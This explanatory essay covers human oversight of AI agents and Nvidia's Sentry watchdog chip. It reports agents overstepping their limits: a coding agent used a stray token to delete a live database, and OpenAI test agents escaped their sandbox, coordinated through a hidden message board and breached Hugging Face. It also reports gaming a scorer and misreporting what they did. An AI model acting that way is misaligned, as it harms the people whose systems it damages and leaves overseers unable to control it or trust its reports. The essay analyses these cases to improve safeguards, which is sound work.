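# Human supervision of AI agents and the limits of hardware watchdog chips

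## Watchdog chips, human checking and what is in dispute

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment system. A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas agents can read files, write and run code, and carry work across a business's systems, according to Nvidia, the world's largest chip company. On 28 September 2026 Nvidia announced a monitor for such agents that runs on a separate chip and can cut an agent off within milliseconds. The announcement added to a dispute about how far such a device can replace people who check what agents do, and about whether those people ever provided much protection.

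An agent runs in a loop. A program sends the model a description of the task, and the model returns text that proposes a next step, such as a command. The program runs the command, adds the result to the description and sends everything back. The loop continues until the model's reply marks the task as finished or something outside stops it. In an example from Nvidia's developer site, an agent goes through a bug report, writes and tests a fix, submits the patch and then asks a person to review it. *Governance & Regulation*, part of an online survey of AI agents, contrasts this with the assumption in most existing AI rules that a person stands between a model's output and its consequences. An agent can take a series of consequential actions, and pass parts of the job to other agents, before anyone looks.

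Suppose a company gives an agent the job of paying its suppliers. Containment means technical limits on what the agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. For example, the company might connect it to only one bank account. The usual tool for containment is a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to confine everything the agent does. Monitoring means watching and recording the agent's actions while it works. Human approval means that a person must agree to a payment before it goes out, and human review means that a person examines payments after the agent has made them. Approval can prevent a mistake but makes the agent wait, while review avoids that delay but happens after the money has gone.

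The phrase "human in the loop" covers both of these and more. A March 2025 Axios article, *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, distinguished three uses of it: a person gives the instructions, takes over at key moments, or audits the finished work. Its example of a takeover was Operator, an OpenAI agent that handed control back to the user when a website required a password or card details.

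Containment and monitoring depend on a policy, a set of written, machine-enforced rules that fix what an agent may access and do. If the policy limits payments to listed suppliers, a payment to anyone else is a boundary crossing, which a program can recognise by comparing two names. An agent that pays a listed supplier for goods that never arrived has broken no rule. It has made an error within permission, a wrong or harmful action that the policy allows. A new rule can turn some of these errors into boundary crossings. For example, the company could forbid paying the same invoice number twice. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and somebody has to check the warehouse to find out that the goods are missing.

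### From the watchdog timer to the watchdog chip

The word "watchdog" comes from the watchdog timer, a simple circuit that counts down, typically for between ten milliseconds and about a minute. A working computer keeps restarting the count. If a fault freezes the computer, the count runs out and the circuit resets the machine, sometimes after switching off its motors and heaters. Engineers build these timers into space probes, which nobody can reach, and into robots, which can injure someone before an operator reacts. They prefer to put the timer in separate hardware because a fault that stops the main program may also stop a software timer.

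The timer detects only a failure to restart the count on time. A program that computes nonsense but restarts the count on schedule will never set it off. Designers address this by having the computer test itself before each restart, so the timer also catches whatever faults the tests catch.

Nvidia's engineers call their monitor, Sentry, an "independent watchdog". A hardware watchdog in this newer sense is a monitor that runs on a separate chip from the agent and can stop it. It works out-of-band, meaning on a separate system that the monitored program cannot alter. Sentry follows the agent's activity, while a watchdog timer only waits for a missing signal. Sentry can therefore detect far more, but like the timer, it depends on what people thought to test for.

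### Five jobs

Safeguarding an agent involves five jobs:

- setting the rules, which means deciding what the agent may access and do, and writing the policy
- observing, or getting a true record of what the agent does
- judging whether an action is right, given what the task was for
- stopping the action, or the agent, in time
- answering for the result: explaining it, repairing the damage and bearing the penalty

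A separate chip suits observing and stopping an agent, since both tasks benefit from speed and from protection against tampering by the agent. An accident in late April 2026 shows how little that helps when nobody has properly set the rules for the agent beforehand. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. After running into a problem with a login credential, the agent found a token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. The token belonged to the company's account with its cloud provider, and the agent used it to delete a storage volume that held the live customer database. A monitor on a separate chip could have recorded the deletion and blocked it almost at once, but only if someone had first written a rule that covered it, such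 as one barring agents in the test environment from deleting storage.

People and machines compete for the job of judging an agent's actions. A person who knows the business can see that a permitted action is stupid. But people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and to approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny after many requests for approval. Some companies now sell software to judge actions. Capsule Security, a startup, released models in September 2026 that assess an agent's intended action just before it runs, so that the customer can allow, flag or block it. SiliconANGLE reported the release in *Capsule Security fine-tunes Nvidia Nemotron models to stop rogue AI agents* (2026).

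Most regulators and advisers on the subject hold that people and companies remain responsible for what AI agents do. That September, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers, and 72% agreed or strongly agreed that it will, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat agents as independent actors, Brinsa reports. Britain's data protection regulator questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about their agent tests, and its technology director, Richard Nevinson, said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely's *AI agents* (2026), which quotes him, cautions that these were enquiries and that the regulator had found nobody in breach.

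Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in the liability law behind such statements, above all for the companies that develop the models. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks existing law can handle many ordinary mistakes, but sees harder questions where delegation turns into loss of control.

An employer can also fill the fifth job simply by writing an employee's name next to the agent. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can follow, when the person nearest to a failed automated system absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. SmarterArticles applies the idea to the employee who signed off on an agent that they did not design, could not fully inspect and had little power to stop. That employee answers for the result without having had a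 real part in the other four jobs, which may protect the employer but protects nobody else.

### September 2026: slow down, or build better guardrails

The dispute over Nvidia's chip grew out of a series of containment failures that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had got past technical controls during a cybersecurity evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own agents had broken out of a supposedly isolated test environment. Other OpenAI models also left their test environments and reached an Australian government system. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"*, reported that tens of thousands of incidents were under investigation by late September. That figure counts every step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, from hijacking a website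 to setting up a message board, so most of the cases may be far milder than the Hugging Face breach.

Some people in the industry concluded that development should slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that models were improving so fast that companies needed to adjust the pace to gain time for safeguards, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed sympathy, according to Hwang Se-woong (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the same week, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British parliament to ban superintelligent AI, according to UnHerd (2026), which was somewhat sceptical about the danger.

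Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took the other side. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that President Trump telephoned him on 14 September while he was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump called the dangers of AI a "hoax", and Huang told the audience that the panic created a false choice. According to Hwang, Huang accepted that real failures of control inside AI companies deserve serious treatment, but denied that they show AI to be uncontrollable. He saw them as the expected troubles of research labs turning into engineering organisations, and recommended the usual engineering remedies of finding the cause, improving the process and monitoring more. Long Yue, writing for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, reports Huang's argument that ordinary engineering control also applies to AI that helps to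 improve AI, because a company may experiment with it internally but must evaluate and test a product before release.

That last argument fits the summer's incidents badly, because the models got out during testing, before any release. A promise to test first does not help much if models can get out of the test environment.

On 25 September OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. Nvidia launched its platform three days later. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, told reporters that, based on what the company knew, the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach. He also expected it to let the industry safely test even the most advanced systems, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026). Bomey sums up Nvidia's position as being that technological guardrails can keep rogue agents under control.

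Nvidia's engineers were more careful in writing. In the blog post that introduced the platform, they respond to the debate about pace by calling for faster safety research and engineering (Nvidia, 2026). They argue that the internet became safe enough for commerce when browsers began treating the code in web pages as untrusted and isolating each page in its own sandbox, and that agents need the same treatment. This argument supports the need for independent controls but does not show that they are sufficient, since a browser's sandbox does not stop people from entering their card numbers on a fraudulent shop's website.

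Nvidia also has a financial interest in the answer. Bomey, citing the market researcher Brad Gastwirth, notes that a monitor running beside every agent needs its own chips. Earlier that month, Nvidia had also agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion. Boitano may still be right about the breach, but the claim came from the company selling the product, and nobody had used the product in that event.

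### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Several writers objected that the dispute rested on a misleading picture. The consultancy Forvis Mazars makes the organisational version of this objection most plainly in *When AI goes rogue*. It attributes the OpenAI incident to "insufficient governance rather than independent malicious intent" and asks who reduced which safeguards and what access became available. Two essays appear to support this view but make more specific arguments.

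In *a bad tool always blames the workman*, Davies (2026) imagines an office macro, a recorded series of operations that a spreadsheet user replays with one keystroke, that emails a friend for help with writing macros. If the reply contains code, the macro runs it. If the code fails, the macro emails the error back for another attempt, and when one friend runs out of ideas, it emails the next. Davies argues that replacing the friends with a chatbot turns this macro into an AI agent. The user is running code that nobody has checked and feeding the output of an unpredictable function back into that function, so the user should expect surprises.

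On this account, the problem in every rogue episode so far is that the loop ran too many times without returning to someone who could supply the necessary context. Davies takes from the cybernetician Ross Ashby the principle that AI should amplify the intelligence of a human decision maker, who sits in the middle of the loop and checks things. He thinks the leading labs have the problem backwards when they treat it as one of alignment, meaning training models to pursue the right goals. He jokes that this is like telling the IT department you need more reliable friends, when you should stop running code you don't understand.

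The joke also weakens the case for human checking, because an IT department that forbids strange code is practising containment. Davies concedes that the world has no IT department, and that people would lose far more from a ban on agents than from a ban on his macro. He doesn't say how often the loop should return to a person, or what happens if that person clicks yes every time.

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) make a philosophical argument that concerns the models more than the people who run them. Ken Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra studies computer science at Oxford. They argue that the fear of rogue AI is contradictory because it imagines a system with great general intelligence that carries out a harmless request so literally that it does terrible damage. A truly general intelligence, they write, would notice when circumstances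 had made its plan absurd, and would go back and question the command. In their view, today's language models cannot do that. The models are "plot extenders", which continue a story from within and never experience the story itself as having stopped making sense, and giving them tools or a body does not by itself change this. Archer and Suhendra therefore see an incident such as the Hugging Face breach as evidence of a limit of the model's generality rather than a rebellion.

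Much depends on how generality is defined. Someone who measures it by the range of tasks a system can do will see no contradiction in a system that does nearly everything well and never questions its orders. Hugging Face suffered the same breach under either description, and *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) uses the word that Archer and Suhendra reject. Still, if Archer and Suhendra are right about the models, the practical consequence for human checking is that someone or something other than the agent has to question the plan.

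### Three positions

No serious author seems to make the most extreme objection to Nvidia's chip, that hardware is useless unless people check what agents produce. Davies comes closest, with his person in the middle of the loop, but even he never calls containment useless. The view would be hard to defend, because a sandbox that keeps an agent out of another company's servers works even when nobody is reading the agent's output.

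A more moderate view is that hardware and people catch different failures, so neither can replace the other. The distinction between boundary crossings and errors within permission supports this view. In practice, so does Nvidia's own advice to business customers. Its *Managing the Risk of Autonomous AI Agents During Mid-Workflow Failures*, last updated in July 2026, recommends combining sandbox policies with manual approval for sensitive actions, but makes no general claim about what machines cannot do. The weakness of this view is that it relies on human approval working, and an approver with no time, no knowledge of the task or no authority to refuse catches no failures.

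Another view is that people cannot keep up with agents, so supervision must rely mainly on automatic enforcement. Nvidia's engineers lean this way when they put enforcement on a separate chip that reacts in milliseconds, but they do not write that people should stop checking. In the Axios article, Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and a vice-president at Amazon Web Services, gives a reason to doubt human supervision, which is that "not all humans are trustworthy". The article also suggests that the promise of a human in the loop may turn out to be a placeholder. It cites a 2024 remark by Altman, who said he had never heard anyone object to using AI against incoming missiles, where there is no time to ask a person, or propose that AI should decide on launching nuclear weapons. He was troubled by the large area in between. Most of what agents do in an office falls in that area, because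 it happens too fast and too often for a person to approve every step, and many of the errors are ones that no written policy covers.

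## Nvidia's Sentry: a monitor on a separate chip

Nvidia's watchdog, Sentry, is part of the Open Agent Safety Platform, a reference design that other companies can build from. Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, a data processing unit, which is in effect a second computer inside the server that takes over its network traffic, storage and security work. OpenShell, an open-source program that confines agents to sandboxes, runs on Nvidia's Vera processor, which does the server's general-purpose computing. In October 2026 Nvidia released an expanded version of the design called the OpenShell Reference Architecture. *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang as saying that agents can "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField". Rubin chips run the AI models.

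### One payment, step by step

Suppose again that an agent pays a company's suppliers. It is allowed to read the invoice folder, contact the payment system, and pay any listed supplier up to €5,000 per invoice. A €4,200 invoice for office chairs arrives.

Before the agent starts, the software that manages the job has OpenShell create a sandbox and load the policy. According to Nvidia's *OpenShell*, the product's web page, OpenShell denies everything by default and then grants the permissions that the declared task needs. The sandbox has to come first because it would give no security if the agent were already running and could choose whether to use it. Nvidia's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, an essay by the company's safety and security teams, makes this point about agent controls in general.

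The agent's loop then starts inside the sandbox. Engineers call the program that runs the loop a harness, and Claude Code and Codex are well-known examples. The harness sends the invoice and the task description to the model, which runs on other hardware. The server's only path to the model runs through the BlueField-4. There, a part of Sentry called DOCA Tower acts as a proxy, which receives each message, inspects it and passes it on. Messages travel encrypted, so the proxy decrypts them before testing them against the company's rules, as Nvidia (2026) explains in a technical post about Sentry.

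The model's reply proposes a payment of €4,200, and the harness turns the proposal into a request to the payment system. Before the request leaves the sandbox, OpenShell's supervisor, a separate program, checks it against the policy. The supervisor also keeps the password for the payment system and adds it only after the request has passed. The agent never holds the password, so it cannot use it for anything else. The PocketOS agent would have found no stray token to use if the company had kept all its credentials this way.

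Sentry follows the same events from its own chip, using both the messages and data from the server's memory. A component called DOCA Argus reads small pieces of that memory without going through the server's operating system, and works out which programs are running, which files they open and what they connect to. It also computes a hash of each program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and compares it with the expected one. Nvidia describes this in an earlier post on BlueField security, along with a companion component that can refuse a program's request to open, read or write a particular file. Because Sentry combines the two sources, it could block a payment request that looked correct but came from an unapproved program.

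Sentry records all this on the BlueField-4 in a form that reveals later changes. If it detects a violation, it can quarantine the agent by cutting the agent's connections. Cutting the connection to the model is enough to end the loop, because the harness then receives no next step. Programs the agent has already started can keep running without the model, which is one reason OpenShell applies the sandbox's limits to them too.

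The invoice for the chairs doesn't set off any of this. The supplier is on the list and the amount is under the limit, so the payment goes out.

### Why the monitor has its own chip

Ordinary security software runs on the computer it protects, so an intruder who takes over the computer can switch the software off or feed it false information. Nvidia gives this as the reason for moving security onto BlueField, where monitoring continues even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. The argument also applies to AI agents, because an agent that can write and run code can, in principle, change anything on its own machine that its permissions or a software flaw allow it to reach. Changing a program on another chip is much harder.

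Running the monitor on a separate chip also helps people who review the agent's work later. When Nvidia launched the platform, it noted that some of the agents that escaped from test environments over the summer had misreported what they did. Sentry takes its record from traffic and memory, not from the agent's account. This may be more useful to reviewers than the quick stop, because they would find nothing wrong if they checked an agent's work against its own false report.

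Software sandboxes sometimes fail, and Nvidia's software has failed too. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, reports that in 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit that allowed escape from a container, a light kind of sandbox. The flaw was in a different product from OpenShell or Sentry. It supports Nvidia's case for a second layer, but it also gives outsiders a reason to test that layer, because the same company makes it.

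The two layers are independent as far as tampering goes, but people in the same company write the rules for both. If somebody types an extra zero into the payment limit and the same figure goes into both sets of rules, OpenShell and Sentry will both let a €42,000 payment through.

OpenShell can run on local machines and in other companies' clouds, but Sentry needs a BlueField-4, so a business that installs only the free software gets the sandbox without the watchdog chip. Even a business with both has to make sure that every relevant action passes through them. In its essay, Nvidia calls any route around the checks a defect of the architecture and asks that security claims name the paths they cover and those they leave out. The checks do not extend to the bank's own computers, so the BlueField-4 cannot reverse the payment for the chairs once it has reached the bank.

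### What the agent tries and what it can do

Nvidia bases its reasoning on a distinction between behavioural and infrastructure controls. Behavioural controls influence what the agent tries to do, and include the instructions in its prompt, the safeguards that developers train into the model, and the logic of the harness. Infrastructure controls, such as the sandbox, the supervisor and Sentry, limit what the agent can do, whatever it tries. For example, an instruction not to pay unlisted suppliers is a behavioural control, while a supervisor that refuses to forward such payments is an infrastructure control.

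Nvidia wants controls in both the harness and the infrastructure, but gives the infrastructure controls final authority. One argument for this is that developers increasingly build harnesses with parts that users can replace, which makes a harness a poor place for a rule that nobody should be able to modify. Another is that safety logic in a harness relies on assumptions about how models behave, and those go out of date as models improve. A limit on payments doesn't rely on such assumptions, so it works the same way for a careless model, a brilliant one, and one that an attacker has misled.

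In the same essay, the company concedes that infrastructure enforcement is not infallible, that "policy can still be wrong", and that outcomes outside the system can remain uncertain. It claims that an approved policy gives the same decision every time and that the agent cannot opt out. That consistency is valuable, but it also means that any mistake in the policy will be repeated.

Nvidia also sorts agents' work into four security profiles and sets minimum controls for each.

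| Profile in Nvidia's essay | Typical work | Required controls |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Coding with disposable data, away from live systems | No live credentials, a restricted network, recorded sessions |
| Connected | Trial work that uses approved services | Short-lived identity, masked data, limits on rate and spending, full logs |
| Production | Changes to live systems or data | Access for the one task only, independent checks, human approval of high-impact actions |
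| Adversarial | Tests of the most capable models, models without guardrails, simulated attacks | No communication unless specifically allowed, automatic quarantine, the strongest isolation |

Nvidia's design for live systems therefore includes human approval, and the company does not claim that the chip can replace people altogether. It leaves customers to decide what counts as high impact. The adversarial profile, which comes closest to the conditions of the summer's escapes, relies on isolation and automatic quarantine and lists no human approval. Elsewhere the essay recommends live supervision of high-impact work as risk rises, so people are probably meant to be present under that profile too, but the table does not require it.

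The supplier agent moves real money, so it falls under the production profile. A company would most likely define "high impact" by payment amount, because software can check an amount. Payments above €5,000 would then go to a person, and smaller ones would go straight through. That one threshold would decide both what the agent may do alone and what a person sees, so a mistaken payment below it would get past both safeguards.

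Nvidia's post on Sentry makes a stronger claim than the essay. It describes Sentry as validating that an agent operates according to its "designed intent". The company using the agent intends it to pay suppliers what they are owed, but the policy only approximates that intention with a list of accounts and a limit of €5,000.

### The invoice inside the limit

The difference shows when the agent goes wrong in several ways. The table assumes that each payment request states the account and the amount in a form that can be checked against the rules.

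| What the agent does | What the rules compare | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sends money to an account that is not on the list | The account with the list | The platform blocks the payment |
| Sends €42,000 instead of €4,200 | The amount with the limit | The platform blocks the payment |
| Pays a listed supplier €4,200 for chairs that never existed | The account and the amount, both of which pass | The money goes out |
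| Tries to pay a genuine invoice for €5,400 | The amount with the limit | The platform blocks a payment that the company owes |

The first two are boundary crossings, and a separate chip is an excellent safeguard against them. It works equally well at any hour, and the agent can't argue its way to an exception. The third is an error within permission. The agent may have misread a quotation as an invoice, or the supplier may have billed for goods it never sent. Either way, the request to the payment system looks the same as a correct one, and Sentry would accurately record it as a permitted payment.

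The genuine invoice for €5,400 shows the opposite problem. Blocking it is safe in a narrow sense, but it leaves the supplier unpaid. Somebody has to look at the invoice and either release the payment or change the limit. If this happens often, there will be pressure to raise the limit to, say, €10,000, and then false invoices of up to that amount will pass too.

Faster enforcement barely helps in the case of the chairs. An error does harm for as long as it takes to recognise it and then stop the agent. A forbidden account number can be recognised almost immediately, so the stopping time matters a great deal. An agent that sends a hundred requests a second sends a thousand in ten seconds but only one in ten milliseconds. The false invoice might go unrecognised for 30 days, until a bookkeeper notices that the chairs are missing. Cutting the stopping time from ten seconds to ten milliseconds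 would then shorten the whole period by about four parts in a million.

Sentry can inspect messages inline, holding each one until the check is complete, or out of band, letting the message continue while the check runs. An inline check can prevent a payment. An out-of-band check may stop the agent's next payment, but however fast it is, it cannot undo the finished payment that raised the alarm. A company that cannot easily recover its money should therefore prefer inline checks despite the delay.

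### Whether better rules or a reading machine could close the gap

One could reply that the company wrote a poor policy. Accountants usually check for false invoices by matching each invoice with a purchase order and a delivery record. The company could have the platform refuse any payment that lacks either document. The chairs have no delivery record, so paying the false invoice would be a boundary crossing, and the machine would stop it.

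This is a strong reply, and a company that leaves out the matching rule is at fault. But the rule works because someone in the warehouse recorded what the lorry delivered. It moves the human check earlier, to a person who can see the goods and settle a question that no approver at a screen could answer. The rule works less well for services. An invoice for two days of legal advice may match the order perfectly even if the advice was useless or took half a day. And if the company has another agent fill in the delivery records, it loses what the rule depended on, a person's record of what arrived.

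OpenShell includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to test whether a policy's permissions stay within a ceiling the organisation has set. If they do not, the prover identifies a specific action that would exceed the ceiling. This is useful when a policy has hundreds of rules and nobody can see what they permit in combination. For example, the prover could show that a new permission from a service provider would let the agent pay an unlisted supplier. The prover cannot judge whether €5,000 is a sensible ceiling for office furniture, because that depends on the business. Nvidia describes the prover's results as evidence for human and AI reviewers who assess changes to the policy.

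The other reply is that software could read the content instead of only comparing accounts and amounts. The security company Trend Micro argued that this was the main thing missing when OpenShell first came out, before Nvidia had announced Sentry. It praised the sandbox, especially for checking policy outside the agent's own process. Its objection concerned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to tools and to other agents. If the policy allows an agent to send traffic to a billing server, OpenShell forwards the request and logs it as approved, without examining what the agent is asking for or whether its instructions came from a source someone had tampered with. Trend Micro regards this as a limit of scope, since a tool for isolating programs isn't meant to judge what they tell each other.

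Trend Micro, which sells security products, recommended adding a check that examines the action itself when an agent uses a tool. It also advised companies to map which agents hand work to which others, and with what credentials, and to halt deployment until they can do so. People need to do this mapping because a chip can't apply a rule about delegation to a chain of agents that nobody knows exists.

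Nvidia has since fixed part of this. For MCP traffic that a customer has configured, OpenShell's supervisor can now allow requests to read data while blocking requests to change it. That would stop an agent with permission to read the accounts from paying anyone. It does not help in the chairs example, because the supplier agent's job is to make payments.

Sentry goes further by using specialised AI models to classify what agents send and receive, and to detect gradual changes in their behaviour. Such a model could probably catch many false invoices. It might flag a price that is twice last year's, or a stationery supplier that has started billing for building work. Suppose, for illustration, that a company receives 10,000 invoices a month, ten of them false, and the model holds back eight of the false ones along with 2% of the genuine ones. The model would hold about 208 invoices, and the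 company would still pay two false ones. A person could check those 208 properly, which nobody could do with all 10,000.

So the gap narrows, perhaps by a lot, but it doesn't close, partly because a person still has to decide about the 208. Only one in 26 of them is false, and a reviewer who finds nothing wrong time after time may stop looking hard. The two false invoices that got through are also likely to be the most convincing. A well-made false invoice can contain the same words as a true one, and then someone has to check whether the goods reached the warehouse. A model with access to delivery records can check those, but it then relies on whoever made them, just as the matching rule did.

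Under Nvidia's design rules, risk signals from these models, such as an anomaly score, may tighten the controls on an agent but must never give it more access. This is a sensible precaution, since attackers would have a reason to deceive a model that could grant access. It also means that even if a model rates the genuine €5,400 invoice as legitimate, the payment stays blocked until a person approves it or changes the rule.

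Trend Micro raised another problem that affects both rules and reading models. Some agents keep notes between jobs, and a false note saved today may influence a payment a month from now. By then, the logs may no longer show when the false note was saved. Sentry's tamper-evident records could help an investigator if the company keeps them long enough and somebody thinks to look back that far.

### What the milliseconds measure

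In its post on the reference architecture, Nvidia (2026) says that Sentry can quarantine agents within milliseconds of detecting a policy violation. Pogorelec reports the claim as measuring from the moment an agent attempts to leave its software boundary. The two starting points are practically the same when Sentry checks for a forbidden account number, but they could be far apart when an AI model has to recognise a slow change in behaviour. The time to detection would then be the more useful figure.

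There seems to be no published account of how Nvidia measured the milliseconds. To judge the figure, readers would need to know what kind of violation the engineers used, how many agents were running, and how often the stop came late or failed. There also seems to be no independent test of Sentry. Pogorelec and Slashdot's *Nvidia Unveils AI Agent Safety Platform With Hardware-Based Watchdog* (2026) both report the figure as the company's own claim.

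Nvidia says CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys its chips, measured sandboxes starting more than three times faster on Vera than on a leading rival processor. Nvidia's earlier post on BlueField claims threat detection up to 1,000 times faster than certain software-only methods, but does not name the software or describe the test.

The claimed stopping time of milliseconds is still plausible, because the traffic already passes through the chip and network equipment routinely drops unwanted messages quickly. But the figures that matter most for staffing are how many violations Sentry misses and how many legitimate actions it interrupts, and a buyer would lack both even if the stopping time were perfectly documented. People would have to find each missed violation by other means and resolve each needless interruption.

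### Who pays for the extra layer

An anonymous commenter on the Slashdot item, "pla", asked who pays for Sentry to run, and added sarcastically that it would look a little unethical if a maker of AI hardware profited from a scheme that uses additional computing for supervision. Vellante (2026), an analyst who likes the product, makes much the same observation about Nvidia's commercial interest in *Nvidia's scale-in play*. He argues that agents make independent enforcement more valuable, and that Nvidia is using this need to expand the role of BlueField. He expects this to give the company a larger part in its customers' infrastructure and a firmer hold on the industry around it.

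Sentry needs little additional computing to compare a request with fixed rules, but more to have AI models read the traffic. According to Pogorelec, Nvidia says that putting Sentry on the BlueField-4 can increase the number of agents a system supports by up to 20%, presumably because it relieves the main processor of monitoring. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced that security companies including CrowdStrike and Cisco had run their agent safety and security models up to 20 times faster on its Groq 3 LPX hardware than on existing systems. Customers who accept the argument for reading every message will therefore need more computing, which Nvidia also sells.

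Because Nvidia has a commercial interest in Sentry, buyers should give more weight to outside tests than to the company's own description, though that interest doesn't show that the product is useless. So far, there seem to be no outside tests.

Managing the system may cost more than the hardware. LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) judged in October that both the cost and the effort of managing the system looked high. For the supplier agent, somebody has to keep the list of suppliers current, set the limits, review proposed changes, deal with blocked payments and respond to alerts. DOCA Argus separates its findings into events, which provide background, and alerts, which call for investigation or a response, and passes both to the tools that a company's security staff already use.

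Nvidia says that a single rack of Vera processors can support more than 11,000 agent environments at once. If one in a thousand raised an alert in a given hour, staff would have at least eleven alerts to investigate from that rack. A company that bought the chips without enlarging its security team might not have enough people to review the complete record.

### Switches that wait for a decision

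Some controls stop an agent only when a person decides to stop it. ServiceNow, a maker of business software, has connected its AI Passport product to Nvidia's platform so that a company can revoke an agent's access across software and hardware within seconds, Pogorelec reports, citing Nvidia. This kill switch is slower than Sentry's quarantine, but it can stop errors that Sentry's rules allow, because a person can use it without a rule, for example when a bookkeeper is suspicious about the missing chairs.

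For this to work, the bookkeeper has to notice the problem, know that the switch exists, and have the authority to halt the company's payments on a suspicion that may be wrong. An employee who expects to get in trouble for stopping the payments, but not for letting them continue, will probably wait for more evidence.

A sudden stop can also do damage. Nvidia warns in its essay that for physical systems, and for services that must remain available, the safer state may be controlled operation instead of an abrupt halt. Somebody has to choose that state in advance. Halting an agent that pays invoices is mostly an inconvenience, but an agent that manages the cooling of a food warehouse would need a plan for keeping the food cold.

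Another group of proposals would build the switch into AI chips themselves. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that works only while it has a valid licence. Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each check the licence's cryptographic signature and block the chip's work if the check failed, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Each licence would include a fresh random number to prevent the owner from reusing an old licence. A memo on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, instead proposes a protected processor next to the AI chip that would check whether the owner's use of the chip follows a set of rules, which could change over time.

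Sentry restrains an agent on behalf of the company that runs it, whereas these licensed chips could restrain the company itself, for instance if a government had prohibited a particular training run. Licensing would be a poor way to stop a bad payment, because disabling a chip could also stop many agents that are working correctly. The chip would enforce the terms of its licence but would not detect whether anything dangerous was happening. Some authority would first have to decide who receives a licence, for how long, and what evidence justifies refusing the next one. That authority would need inspectors who understand what the chips are doing, and the power to refuse a large company. If it renewed every licence on request, the circuits would do little more than protect against the use of stolen chips.

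## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: who noticed and who acted

Two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a monitoring tool caught agents in the same kind of test misusing OpenAI's internal network. The staff on call traced the alert to the test and advised letting it continue. So people had a chance to intervene, although later parts of the incident were too fast and too large for anyone to follow by reading along.

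### A test with safeguards switched off

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that it had trained to be especially persistent. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had left off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each to work alone.

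In Nvidia's terms, OpenAI had removed behavioural controls and was relying on infrastructure. The missing controls seem to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness.

No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the tasks, and some of them may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. The boundary of the test environment failed, and hundreds of agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI at first described this as a search for the answers, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their report, *Brief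 independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, came from an investigation for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents were worried about, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

### From the first note to the public admission

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published in August. The end date of the attack comes from Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Times are in UTC.

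| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent left a note for others on a shared internal server | OpenAI reports no response |
| About 26 May | Agents used the notes as a message board and reached the internet | An internal team observed both |
| 27 June | Agents probed the internal network | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the run need not stop |
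| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the server and knocked it out | Responders found that agents had taken it over, shut it down and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and built a new message board | Nobody intervened |
| 11–13 July | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and took data and passwords | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off network access |
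| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | Agents took over part of OpenAI's cloud systems | An alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents and then admitted responsibility |

Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI handled its investigation, so the account of who knew what inside OpenAI relies on what the company has said. Much of that account is embarrassing to OpenAI, which makes it easier to believe, but an outside investigator might have found more.

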